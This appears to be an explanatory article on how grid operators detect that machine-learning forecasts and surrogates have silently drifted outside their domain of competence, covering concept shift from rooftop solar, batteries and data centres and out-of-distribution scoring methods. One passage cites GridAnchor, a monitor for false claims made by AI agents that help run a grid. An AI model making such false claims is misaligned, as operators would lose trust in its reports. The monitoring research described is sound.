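# Detecting when AI in energy infrastructure has silently left its domain of competence

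## What it means for a grid model to leave its domain of competence

Electric utilities and grid operators use machine-learning models, programs that learn rules from past data, to estimate things they cannot yet measure or have no time to calculate. Some of these models forecast electricity demand, while others approximate the physics of the network or rank equipment by its risk of breaking. A model's domain of competence is the set of conditions under which its errors stay within the limit required for its use. A model can leave that domain while its forecasts still arrive on time and look plausible. A silent failure is a loss of accuracy that the model's outputs, stated confidence and software logs do not reveal.

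### Three example models

PJM, the company that operates the grid in all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, D.C., forecasts demand (load) for every hour of the next seven days. The inputs are past demand and weather, a marker for weekdays and holidays, and a weighted average of three vendors' weather forecasts. PJM uses several neural networks, along with algorithms that search for similar past days, and dispatchers then adjust the results by hand (PJM, 2023). They use the finished forecast to decide which power stations to start for the following day and whether a line or generator can go out of service for repair.

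PJM has to publish its day-ahead demand forecast by 1 p.m., and the winter morning peak falls between 7 and 9 a.m. the next day, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), so forecasters wait 18 to 20 hours to learn whether they predicted the peak correctly. Machine-learning practitioners call the true outcome a label, and the time between making a prediction and learning its outcome the label delay.

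A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slower physical calculation. The usual calculation is power flow, which finds the voltages and the power on every line from the output of each generator, the demand at each substation and the state of the lines. Stability studies go further and simulate the seconds after a fault. To build a surrogate, engineers solve many cases in full and fit a neural network to the pairs of inputs and solutions. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), describes surrogates for optimal power flow, the search for the best generation plan that respects the network's limits. These surrogates are fast enough to inform dispatch decisions in near real time. The label delay, or the wait for a correct answer to compare with the surrogate's, is the time the full calculation takes.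 An engineer can choose to wait in any single case, but waiting in every case would give up the surrogate's speed advantage.

Predictions of transformer failure take much longer to check. Entergy Louisiana, a utility, feeds smart-meter data into a model that predicts which distribution transformers, the units that lower the voltage for a street or a few houses, are close to failing. Crews then replace those units early. A transformer that the model ranks as safe may run for years before it fails and reveals the error, and nobody can check whether a replaced transformer would have failed. Stewart and colleagues relay a figure of 536 outages prevented by the utility's system, which also reroutes power around faults. Any part of that count that comes from early replacement is therefore an estimate.

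### Where the boundary lies

The range of the training data does not settle where a model's competence ends. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of an image classifier as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer, whatever images its developers trained it on. A forecast in megawatts is never exactly correct, so for grid models the definition needs a tolerance. Let X be the inputs, Y the outcome and f(x) the prediction for a particular input x. The expected error at x is

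e(x) = E[ |Y − f(x)| given X = x ],

and the domain of competence is the set of all x for which e(x) ≤ ε, where ε is the error that the user can tolerate. The average in this formula is there for a reason. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, who work on models of material properties, also draw the boundary with an error threshold. They point out that a single prediction far outside the domain can land close to the truth by luck, and so they judge groups of predictions as well as single ones.

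Someone has to choose the tolerance ε. PJM's monthly reviews single out each day when the peak-hour forecast missed by more than 3%, which RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025) call the operator's forecast error benchmark. At a demand of 140,000 megawatts, 3% is 4,200 megawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. The usual error is smaller. Smoker and Kimmel's *System Operations Report* (2026) puts the average peak-hour error for July 2026 at 1.77%. ISO New England's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), the procedure that governed forecasting for the six New England states until at least late 2025, also took duration into account. Forecasters had to issue an update when demand differed from the forecast by more than 400 megawatts and they expected the gap to last. Two users of one forecast may well need different tolerances, and the same model then has a different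 domain of competence for each.

The data alone cannot show where a model's domain ends. Guérin and colleagues took a classifier of everyday photographs and brightened the test images in steps. Accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, with no point in the decline that marked where familiar images ended. Aviation regulators ask designers to specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend a model to work. In the aviation literature, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these intended conditions from those that the training data cover, and both from the region where the model is acceptably accurate. A model may generalise beyond its training data and fail inside them, so the paper treats novelty as a rough proxy for error at best.

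### Covariate shift, concept shift and drift

Probability theory splits the behaviour of a system into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X).

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y given X) is how often each outcome follows from a given input. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y given X) stays the same. For example, hot afternoons become more common, but each degree of heat adds as much demand as before. In concept shift, P(Y given X) changes, so the same temperature on the same weekday now goes with a different demand. Names vary in the literature. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses the terms virtual and real drift, and calls both "concept drift".

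Under pure covariate shift, the expected error e(x) at each input does not change, so the boundary of the domain stays where it was, but the grid operates outside it more often. Concept shift changes e(x) and moves the boundary. Conditions that the model handled well last year can then fall outside its domain this year, even if the distribution of inputs has not changed.

Which of the two an engineer sees depends partly on what the model receives as input. Suppose that some variable Z affects demand and the model has no data on it. Then

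P(Y given X) = Σ P(Y given X, z) × P(z given X), summed over the values z of Z,

and a change in how often each z occurs will look like a change in the relation between X and Y. School closures are a case in point. PJM reports that schools announce them between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., long after the 1 p.m. deadline, and that remote work has made closures more common. To a model without closure data, a given temperature appears to produce less demand than it used to. Rooftop solar has the same effect where a model takes no account of it. Jon Black, load forecasting manager at ISO New England, warned in an article that Energy Central's *ISO New England Implements BTM PV Aware Load Forecasting Methodology* quotes that such models "will generally exhibit deteriorating forecast performance". Adding the missing variable to the inputs can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift, which is easier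 to notice.

Drift is covariate shift or concept shift that unfolds over time. Heidrich, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptively coping with concept drifts in energy time series forecasting using profiles*, distinguish four patterns:

- Sudden drift is an abrupt change. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) gives the COVID-19 lockdowns and wildfires in Alberta as examples.
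- In gradual drift the old and new behaviour alternate, with the new one taking up more and more of the time.
- Incremental drift is a succession of small changes, each slightly different from the last.
- In recurring drift an old behaviour comes back. The first cold spell of a winter is a plausible example, and PJM named demand modelling among its challenges in that of December 2025, in PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026).

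Heidrich and colleagues merge the gradual and incremental patterns in their tests because the two look alike in recorded demand. Slow drift is also easy to overlook in totals. In the Alberta data, demand in the Calgary area fell by just 0.3% because population growth raised demand while new rooftop panels lowered it slightly more.

### Familiar inputs and wrong answers

Familiarity and accuracy can come apart in both directions, which gives four combinations.

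| | Prediction accurate | Prediction inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary July weekday in PJM, with a forecast error under 2% | *The silent cell.* PJM on January 20, 2026: a cold workday, well within the range of recent winters, with demand far below the forecast |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A surrogate receives a mix of generator outputs absent from its training cases, but line flows respond almost in proportion and the answer holds (a hypothetical case) | PJM on July 15 and 16, 2026: smoke and cooler air, with demand far below the forecast |

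The January example comes from Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, PJM's review of that month. Colder air ordinarily raises winter demand. On January 20 the air was colder, but demand at the peak hour was more than 3% below the forecast. PJM had seen lower temperatures in recent winters. The demand-weighted average temperature across PJM fell to 11°F during that cold spell, compared with 5°F in January 2025 and 4°F in December 2022. The only explanation Smith and Kimmel offer is that January 20 was the Tuesday after a public holiday. This is the best fit for the silent cell in PJM's recent reviews, though one day is not enough to tell whether the relation between temperature and demand had changed or people had merely extended a long weekend.

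Most large misses have a simpler cause, the weather. The reviews for January and July 2026 list eleven days above the 3% line, and PJM attributes ten of them to weather, usually because it differed from the forecast. In those cases the demand model may have worked correctly with a wrong input. On some days the weather is only part of the cause. On January 22 PJM expected a record peak of 147 gigawatts for January 27, during Winter Storm Fern, but Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent monitor of PJM's market, notes that actual demand stayed below 140. The day was 6°F warmer than forecast, and PJM also blames closed schools and government offices. It says it understands the effect of temperature better than the effect of closures.

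Whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on which variables someone records. Smoke is probably rare in PJM's historical data, so a monitor that tracked smoke or sunlight would have flagged the smoky days of July as unusual. A monitor that tracked only temperature, humidity and the day of the week would have classed them as mild summer weekdays, and the misses would belong in the silent cell.

Judging a forecast by whether its input looks normal can lead to two kinds of error, with different consequences. An operator who discards an accurate forecast because the input looks strange loses the use of a good model on the days when guidance is scarcest. Trusting an inaccurate forecast because the input looks normal may leave too few or too many power stations running the next morning.

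### Randomness, ignorance and stated confidence

Many models attach a measure of confidence to each prediction, and it would be convenient if that measure widened whenever the model left its domain. Usually it does not widen enough. To see why, split the expected squared error at an input x into two parts:

E[ (Y − f(x))² given X = x ] = Var(Y given X = x) + ( E[Y given X = x] − f(x) )².

The variance term is randomness in the outcome, or aleatoric uncertainty. Even a perfect model would have this error, because two days with identical inputs still differ in demand. When the input is a forecast temperature, the term also includes ordinary weather-forecast error. The squared gap on the right measures how far the model is from the true average. Uncertainty about the size of this gap is called epistemic, because it comes from limited knowledge. More data from current conditions can reduce the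 gap but not the variance.

Modellers typically set a model's stated confidence from its past errors, so it reflects how much outcomes varied around the predictions in the training period. In an invented example, demand at noon on mild April days used to vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 400 megawatts. New rooftop panels then reduce that demand by 1,200 megawatts. The model still predicts the old demand with the same stated confidence, and it misses by three standard deviations.

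Averaging several models helps only partly. Schultz and colleagues trained ensembles, sets of models fitted to different samples of the same data, and used the disagreement among members to measure uncertainty. They calibrated that measure on held-out data, then tested it on materials less and less like the training set. If the uncertainties were right, the errors divided by the stated uncertainty would follow a standard bell curve. Far from the training data, they generally did not, and the errors grew. These tests covered unfamiliar inputs, and ensembles are likely to do worse under concept shift, because every member has learned the same outdated relation and all of them can agree on the same wrong number.

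### What a monitor can observe

A monitor (a program or person that checks a model in use) needs evidence beyond the model's own confidence. It can detect covariate shift by comparing the model's inputs with the training data before anyone acts on a prediction, but it cannot detect a concept shift this way if the cause lies outside the recorded variables.

Outputs are available just as early. ISO New England's forecasters compare the outputs of several demand models and give less weight to any model that diverges from the rest or has done badly over the past week. Some monitors also use the model's internal state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that European aviation guidance lists a model's internal representation, along with its inputs and outputs, as something to monitor. The paper argues that an image can look valid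 and yield a confident answer while the network's internal state lacks the features a sound answer depends on. A utility that buys its forecasts from a vendor may have no access to that internal state.

Physical constraints offer a firmer test where they apply. The power entering any point of a network must equal the power leaving it, so if a surrogate's answer breaks that balance by more than a small margin, an engineer can tell it is wrong without running the full calculation. An answer that satisfies the balance may still be wrong in other ways. Physical constraints are much less useful for checking demand forecasts, because no physical law determines how many people will switch on a heater.

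Only outcomes measure a model's error directly, and they arrive after the label delay. PJM's forecasting team reviews its errors every day, but a utility that waited for outcomes to check its transformer rankings could first spend several years' replacement budget on the wrong units.

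## How the energy transition changes the data that models learned from

A demand model learns from past data how much power people draw from the grid on, say, a mild Tuesday in April. Rooftop panels, heat pumps, electric cars, batteries and data centres change that amount without changing how often such days occur. For a model whose inputs are the weather and the calendar, each of these causes a concept shift. Extreme weather changes the inputs themselves, so its first effect is covariate shift. The changes also happen at different speeds. Panels spread over years, but a large data centre can connect in one step, and a new tariff can shift the demand of thousands of households to a different hour on the day it takes effect.

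### Rooftop solar

Engineers call rooftop solar "behind the meter" because it sits on the customer's side of the electricity meter, so the grid operator sees its output only as lower demand. Net load is demand minus wind and solar output. For a model of metered demand, the subtracted part is rooftop output, which the utility usually does not measure. Utilities typically know which customers own panels, because owners apply for a special tariff, but they know little else about the installations, according to *Clustering Interval Load with Weather to Create Scenarios of Behind-the-Meter Solar Penetration* (2024). Testing a net-load forecaster only at today's share of solar would reveal little about its accuracy next year. The paper proposes to judge a forecaster by how well its accuracy holds up as solar's share of annual demand rises.

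Australia shows how fast that share can change. Homes and businesses installed 1.0 GW of rooftop solar between April and June 2026, 74% more than in the same months of 2025, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Consumer energy resources*. But annual installations fell from 3.2 GW in 2024 to 2.8 GW in 2025 because installers switched to fitting batteries for part of the year, according to the regulator's *Small-scale Renewable Energy Scheme*. WattClarity's *The long-term trend of forecast errors for daily peak demand in QLD* estimates that rooftop capacity in Queensland rose from roughly 1 GW to around 4.5 GW over seven summers, which works out to about 25% a year.

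A simple example shows what this rate does to a model. Suppose engineers train a demand model when 2 GW of rooftop solar produces 1.4 GW at a clear noon and 0.2 GW at an overcast one. The model receives cloud cover but no figure for installed capacity, so it learns to expect those two reductions in demand. Capacity then grows 25% a year, everything else stays the same, and nobody updates the model. After n years, its forecast for a clear noon is too high by

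1.4 × (1.25ⁿ − 1) GW,

and for an overcast noon the factor 0.2 replaces 1.4. The last column of the table covers a variant that also uses the previous day's demand.

| Years since training | Rooftop capacity (GW) | Error at a clear noon (GW) | Error at an overcast noon (GW) | Error at a clear noon after an overcast one, with yesterday's demand as an input (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
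| 2 | 3.13 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 1.14 |

The temperatures, cloud and weekdays in this example are all ordinary, so a monitor that checked only those inputs would not detect a problem. If the user can tolerate an error of 0.5 GW, the model's forecasts stay within its domain of competence for about 16 months at clear noons and more than five years at overcast ones. The usual accuracy statistics may also miss the error. PJM's 3% benchmark applies to the hour of highest demand, which on a winter day often falls before sunrise or after sunset, when panels produce nothing.

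Many forecasters also give their models recent demand. Suppose the model starts from yesterday's noon demand and adjusts it for the change in weather, using the relation it learned in training. From one clear day to the next, the error is almost zero, because yesterday's demand already reflects the new panels. But the model still lowers its forecast by 1.2 GW when the sky goes from overcast to clear, and after three years the true drop is 2.34 GW. Demand is therefore 1.14 GW below the forecast at the first clear noon after an overcast one, and 1.14 GW above it at the first overcast noon after a clear one. Over a year these errors roughly cancel, so the forecast shows no bias, and the large errors occur only on days when the weather changes.

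Using recent demand as an input does make the shift easier to notice. After three years, yesterday's noon demand is lower than it was in the training data for the same weather. A monitor that checked demand and weather together could detect this before the next forecast went out.

An experiment in *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) suggests that recent demand is a poor substitute for solar data. The researchers took hourly household demand from Houston, added realistic solar profiles where needed, and trained two neural networks of the same design to forecast one hour ahead. One received only the past 168 hours of net load. The other also received past solar output, a simple forecast of the next hour's solar output and a marker for whether panels were present. The network without solar data made large errors around midday. The extra inputs greatly reduced those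 errors, while accuracy at night stayed similar. Because some of the solar output was artificial, the size of the gain may differ at a real utility.

Fresh training data do not entirely remove the problem. PJM trains its demand models on three years of history. If solar capacity grows 25% a year, average capacity over those three years is only 73% of today's. Suppose panels produce 1.4 GW at noon on a clear day. A model fitted to that history, with no input that tracks capacity or recent demand, would over-forecast noon demand by about 0.38 GW on its first day of use. That is slightly more than the error in the table for a model left unchanged for a year. PJM's models update every hour as new demand figures arrive, which should remove part of such an error.

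### Heat pumps and electric vehicles

A heat pump draws more power as the weather gets colder, both because the house loses heat faster and because the pump becomes less efficient. Each degree of cold therefore adds more electricity demand than it used to where heat pumps replace gas furnaces, and less where they replace electric resistance heaters. In both cases, the relation between temperature and demand changes mostly at low temperatures. A model's errors may therefore not show the effect of heat pumps installed between April and October until the first cold spell, when half a year of gradual change appears at once.

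The switch to electric heating has gone further in some regions than in others. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how staff checked federal statistics on electric heating to see whether a switch could explain winter forecasts that were too low. They found no significant switch in PJM's territory.

Electric vehicles add demand at hours that depend on habits and tariffs. In their review of earlier work in *Uncovering Residential PV–EV Co-Adoption from Smart-Meter Data*, Zheng and Wang (2026) note that home charging tends to cluster in the late afternoon and evening, whereas solar lowers net load around midday. Households with both solar panels and an electric vehicle often move their charging into sunny hours. A tariff can also shift charging, and it may create a new peak if it gives every household the same cheap hour. A forecaster who added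 a fixed block of evening demand for each new car could get both the size and the hour wrong.

Utilities may be able to recover some of the missing information from their own meters. Zheng and Wang trained models on half-hourly data from homes in Victoria, Australia, to recognise three-week periods with solar or car-charging activity. Their neural network identified 84% of the periods labelled as having charging but no solar, the hardest class. They had no measurements from the chargers and inferred the charging labels from jumps in household demand, so the 84% measures agreement with a rule for spotting such jumps.

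Charging behaviour also changes at individual stations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavior-Guided Online Probabilistic Forecasting Method for Electric vehicle Charging Loads*, compared each station's past seven days with a fixed baseline from its early history. They used seven measures, including average load, the peak hour and the share of hours with no charging, and used the differences to adjust how fast the forecasting model adapted. Across ten stations, this cut the mean squared error of one-hour-ahead forecasts by 15.3% against the best competing method. The gain suggests that behaviour drifts enough for adaptation to improve forecasts. However, ten stations are a small sample, and changes at single stations may partly average out over a whole grid.

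### Batteries

Home batteries have recently changed the shape of Australian demand faster than solar has. Homes in the National Electricity Market, which covers the eastern and southern states, had 251,119 batteries at the end of March 2026, according to pv magazine's *Solar break quarterly generation records in Australia in Q1* (2026). The Clean Energy Regulator counted 111,000 installations nationwide in the following three months. It had expected 350,000 to 520,000 for all of 2026, and attributed the wide range to the difficulty of projecting uptake in a new subsidy programme.

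The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs this market and the grid in Western Australia, described the effect in its *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026). Average demand on the eastern grid between April and June was only 0.5% lower than a year earlier, but the pattern within the day changed much more. Rooftop solar output grew by 6.9%, yet daytime demand rose because home battery charging, industry and data centres added more demand than the extra solar offset. Evening demand fell because batteries supplied homes after sunset and mild weather reduced heating.

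In the worked example, a modeller could remove the error at noon by extrapolating the growth of solar and adding the right amount of new capacity. On a grid where households now store part of their solar output, the same correction would make the forecast too low.

To predict demand from batteries that respond to prices, a forecaster also needs to predict the price. Large batteries in Australia mostly take dispatch instructions from AEMO, so AEMO can see what they do. Their average daytime charging still rose by 1,009 MW (211%) in a year, and batteries set the market price in 36% of trading intervals, up from 17%. A price model trained a year earlier would have learned from a market in which other generators set most prices. Smaller resources that react to prices without taking instructions are harder to track. AEMO's *Price Responsive Reporting Guidelines* (2025) require it to publish figures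 on their uptake and on forecast accuracy every quarter, and to comment each year on how they affect its forecasting.

Some pricing schemes change demand suddenly. *AEMO says batteries, big and small, cutting power prices* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Solar Sharer, an Australian scheme that offers households free electricity for a few hours around midday, was already causing a major jump in demand at 11 a.m. each day. This is sudden drift at a fixed time of day. A model trained on earlier years would not have learned to predict this jump, though a few weeks of new data should be enough to reveal it.

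### Data centres

The demand of a data centre depends on how much computation its users request. Stewart and colleagues describe this load as decoupled from the weather and time of day, the variables on which grid forecasting traditionally relies. Let D be the data-centre load and Y₀ all other demand, so that total demand is Y = Y₀ + D. If D is unrelated to the model's inputs X and to the rest of demand, then

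E[Y given X] = E[Y₀ given X] + E[D], and
Var(Y given X) = Var(Y₀ given X) + Var(D).

A new data centre thus affects both parts of the expected error. The average demand rises by E[D], and an outdated model misses by that amount every hour until someone corrects it or recent demand reveals the increase. The variance rises by Var(D), which extra weather data will not reduce. Only information about the computing itself, such as a schedule from the data centre's operator, could reduce it.

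AEMO forecasts that consumption from the eastern grid will rise from 178 terawatt-hours in 2024–25 to around 229 in 2034–35, an average of about 2.5% a year, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMO forecasts 229TWh of renewable energy generation by 2035*. Data centres are a main driver, along with electrification by businesses and new industrial users. Growth can be much more sudden at a single substation, which may see most of its increase on the day a data centre connects.

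### Hotter and colder extremes

Extreme weather pushes a model's inputs to the edge of its training data or beyond, at irregular intervals. *Record renewables output and batteries protect grid* (Hannam, 2026) reports that a heatwave in Australia pushed demand to its highest levels ever in early December 2026. In Victoria, a heatwave on January 27 of that year broke a 17-year-old peak-demand record by nearly 200 MW, according to Renew Economy's *Big and small batteries fundamentally changing the grid and its planning blueprint*. A model trained on the previous three years of data would have had no example of Victorian demand at that level.

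Such a day is rarely a pure covariate shift, because the way demand responds to heat may have changed since the last comparable day. Victorian households with batteries exported power during that January evening's peak, after drawing more from the grid than other homes in mid-morning, according to AEMO data in Renew Economy's *Solar and battery households help grid by importing more during day*. Few homes had batteries when the old record was set, so data from that earlier heatwave would have matched this one's temperatures but not how households used the grid.

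### Forecast misses on record

In their reviews, operators seldom blame drift for a particular day's forecast error. The best-documented large miss is PJM's forecast for December 23, 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott reached its territory. PJM first forecast a peak of 124,600 MW for that day. Forecasters and dispatchers raised the forecast on December 22, and the final figure was 126,968 MW, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023). The actual peak that evening was 136,010 MW, including demand that customers cut at PJM's request. The final forecast was therefore about 9,000 MW, or 6.6%, too low. PJM's average error at the peak hour that month was 2.20%, according to its *System Operations Report* for December 2022.

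That level of demand was close to the peak PJM had predicted for an average winter, and the day was not among its ten highest winter days. The day was unusual because temperatures fell steeply over a holiday weekend, producing what the American Public Power Association's summary of PJM's review calls unprecedented demand for December. Demand climbed through the day, as it does in summer, instead of dipping after the morning peak as it normally does in winter. Three years of training data can contain only three Christmas weekends, and PJM acknowledges that its models are less accurate on holidays. There is also no sign of a change in heating, so the miss looks more like a rare event than drift.

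PJM also underestimated demand for the next morning. At 5:45 a.m. on December 23, it forecast 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. on December 24, which was 8.62% too low, according to Sotkiewicz's *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*. Staff reviewed the forecast later on December 23, while demand was still below that day's prediction. They attributed the shortfall to the holiday and expected it to last into the next day. Hours later, demand rose above the forecast. Recent demand had misled experienced staff, and it could mislead a model in the same way, because a few hours of low demand can fit either a temporary or a lasting change.

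It would be wrong to describe Elliott as a failure of AI, because staff helped produce the forecast that missed and generator outages caused most of the emergency. Staff had adjusted several models' forecasts for December 23 in the right direction, but not far enough. PJM had planned for about 158,000 MW of capacity, enough to cover the extra demand, but by 4 p.m. more than 28,000 MW of generation was out of service. PJM still avoided cutting off customers.

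Of PJM's large forecast misses in January and July 2026, only the one on January 20 may be a concept shift. Most of the others came from inaccurate weather forecasts, and the mid-July smoke was a rare event. PJM names data centres as one cause of changes in the relation between temperature and demand, but it did not attribute any of these misses to them. The 2020 lockdowns are a clearer case of drift, because people changed where and when they used electricity within days while the weather stayed ordinary.

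Operators anticipated the record lows in demand that rooftop solar has caused in Australia. On October 4, 2025, demand on the eastern grid fell to 9,666 MW at noon while rooftop solar met 61% of what people were using, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW* (2025). In South Australia, demand has fallen as low as −209 MW, according to AEMO's *2025 South Australian Electricity Report* (2025). AEMO's *Forecast Accuracy Report* (2024) found that the year's minimum demand had fallen within the forecast range in every region. Those long-range forecasts do not show how well day-ahead models did, but they show that an operator can keep up with a strong drift when it tracks the cause.

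AEMO's chief executive, Daniel Westerman, told a conference in June 2026 that the organisation had not expected home batteries to change the shape of demand so much without central coordination, according to Renew Economy's *Passive home batteries deliver “enormous benefits” to the grid, says AEMO* (2026). He said that if asked a year earlier, "we wouldn't have pointed to such an impact". This drift was real, and it was welcome because it lowered evening peaks. Westerman described AEMO's expectations but gave no forecast error in megawatts.

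### Models trained before and after drift

Reviews of single days cannot separate drift from everything else that happened. Comparing models trained on different periods comes closer to doing so. *Short term net load forecasting using computational intelligence techniques* (Laouali, Italiano and colleagues, 2023) uses net-load data from the points in Portugal where the national transmission network meets local distribution networks. The data contain large, sudden changes, which the researchers think may come from the growth of generation and other equipment behind the meter.

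The researchers compared three kinds of forecaster: an adaptive random forest, a recurrent neural network, and a combination of several standard machine-learning methods. The adaptive forest is a set of decision trees that keeps learning as data arrive and includes a drift detector. In one scenario, the researchers trained the models on a long history that included the drift, and in the other, they ended training before the drift began. The adaptive forest handled the drift better and outperformed the conventional methods, especially where net-load patterns changed most.

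The second scenario is close to the rooftop-solar example, but uses real data instead of an assumed growth rate. It supports the view that a model fitted once will become less accurate over time, which is also the premise of *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023). That paper extends continuous updating from a single expected value to the range of possible outcomes, because an operator managing risk needs to know how far demand might differ from the forecast. The Portuguese result is weaker evidence for drift detectors. The adaptive forest both detected drift and learned from new observations, so a forest that learned without a detector might have done nearly as well.

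## Scoring how unfamiliar a single input is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unlike the training data a single input is. A monitor computes the score before anyone uses the prediction and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers usually score ordinary inputs held out of training and pick a value that only a small share of the scores exceed, say 1%. If conditions stay the same, about 1% of future inputs will trigger a false alarm, which for an hourly forecast is about 88 false alarms a year.

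The share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor catches at that threshold depends on the score and on how strange the inputs are. Researchers often combine detection and false alarms in one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a monitor with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1% of hours are unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, only about one alarm in six is correct.

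### Range checks and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest check records a normal range for each variable, such as the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, and flags any input with a value outside it. The operator can see which variable is unusual, but false alarms become more common as variables are added. With 50 independent variables, each outside its range 2% of the time, 64% of ordinary inputs have at least one value out of range. Wider ranges reduce false alarms but also miss more unusual values.

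Range checks also miss unusual combinations of normal values. Suppose a model forecasts demand on summer afternoons, and its inputs include yesterday's temperature and demand at 2 p.m. In the training data, temperature averages 25°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, demand averages 10 GW with a standard deviation of 1 GW, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If both follow a bell curve, the normal ranges are 13.4 to 36.6°C and 7.7 to 12.3 GW. An input of 33°C and 8.8 GW passes both checks. But in the training data, demand on 33°C afternoons averaged 11.44 GW, with a standard deviation of only 0.44 GW. The new demand reading is 2.64 GW below that average, or six standard deviations. New rooftop solar panels could produce such a reading.

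Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For an input x, it is

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ],

where μ is the average of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how they vary together. With two variables this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation and z₁ and z₂ are the distances of temperature and demand from their averages, in standard deviations. Here z₁ = 1.6 and z₂ = −1.2, so D² = (2.56 + 3.456 + 1.44) / 0.19 = 39.2. For two bell-curve variables, the share of ordinary inputs farther away than d is exp(−d²/2), which gives a threshold of 3.03 for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

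| Yesterday at 2 p.m. | Temperature in range? | Demand in range? | Mahalanobis distance | Alarm at 3.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33°C and 11.2 GW | Yes | Yes | 1.7 | No |
| 33°C and 8.8 GW | Yes | Yes | 6.3 | Yes |

The two demand values are equally far from the 10 GW average, but only the one that does not fit the temperature triggers the alarm.

Thresholds taken from a formula can be badly off when the data do not follow a bell curve. *GridAnchor* (2026) describes a system for spotting false claims by AI agents that help run a grid. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, a comparison method that assumed bell-curve noise produced a rate of 0.9%. A threshold that is too high causes fewer false alarms but also misses more real cases. GridAnchor's own threshold, which the researchers calibrated on held-out scores, produced 5.07%. That rate held only under ordinary conditions, and it rose to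 16.74% among true claims made at the same moment as a false one.

Mahalanobis distance also works best when the training data form a roughly elliptical cloud, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes in its comparison of detectors. A year of demand plotted against temperature looks more like a V, because demand rises in both cold and hot weather, and the correlation between the two may be close to zero. A mild day with demand 1.5 standard deviations above average falls between the arms of the V, where there may be no training data, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.5.

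*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) compares distance with range checks on a surrogate that simulates 72 hours of a severe reactor accident. The researchers averaged the Mahalanobis distance of the surrogate's predicted states over each run. This average had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the error, against −0.15 for the share of values outside their normal ranges. They then accepted only runs with distances below the 40th percentile and sent the rest to the full simulation. This caught all 18 failures among 550 test runs, counting a run as a failure if it was less accurate than always predicting each variable's average. It also flagged 330 of the other 532 runs, a false-alarm rate of 62%. The perfect detection rate is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the 40% level after comparing several on the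 same runs. Across four trained versions of the surrogate, an average of 8.8% of accepted runs still broke a separate limit on errors in core temperature.

### Nearest neighbours, density and reconstruction error

Another score is the distance from an input to its nearest training example, or to the fifth or tenth nearest so that one odd example does not decide the result. Engineers first put all variables on a common scale. This score assumes nothing about the shape of the data, so it would flag the mild day in the gap of the V. For hourly data, engineers should set the threshold using whole weeks kept out of training. If they hold out random hours, each will have a near-copy in the training data an hour earlier or later, and the threshold will be too low.

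The weakness of nearest-neighbour distance is that it counts every variable equally, including those that hardly affect the prediction. A network with many measurement points also produces so many variables that most inputs are at similar distances from one another (Zhang, 2026, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*). The nearest neighbour is then not much nearer than the rest.

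Density estimates measure how common inputs like the new one were in training. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training example and adds up the bumps, while a Gaussian mixture fits a handful of overlapping ellipses. The alarm triggers when the new input's density is lower than that of 99% of held-out inputs. The result depends heavily on the width of the bumps. If they are too narrow, every new input looks strange, and if they are too wide, they fill real gaps such as the one in the V. A very cold night will also have a low density because such nights are rare, even if the model forecasts them well.

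An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. It learns the regularities of its training data, such as the usual shape of daily demand. The score is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, and engineers again set the threshold from held-out inputs. But *OOD-RL-Bench* warns that autoencoders can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well. For example, a day of completely flat demand might be easy to rebuild even if the training data contained no such day.

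### Scores that use the model itself

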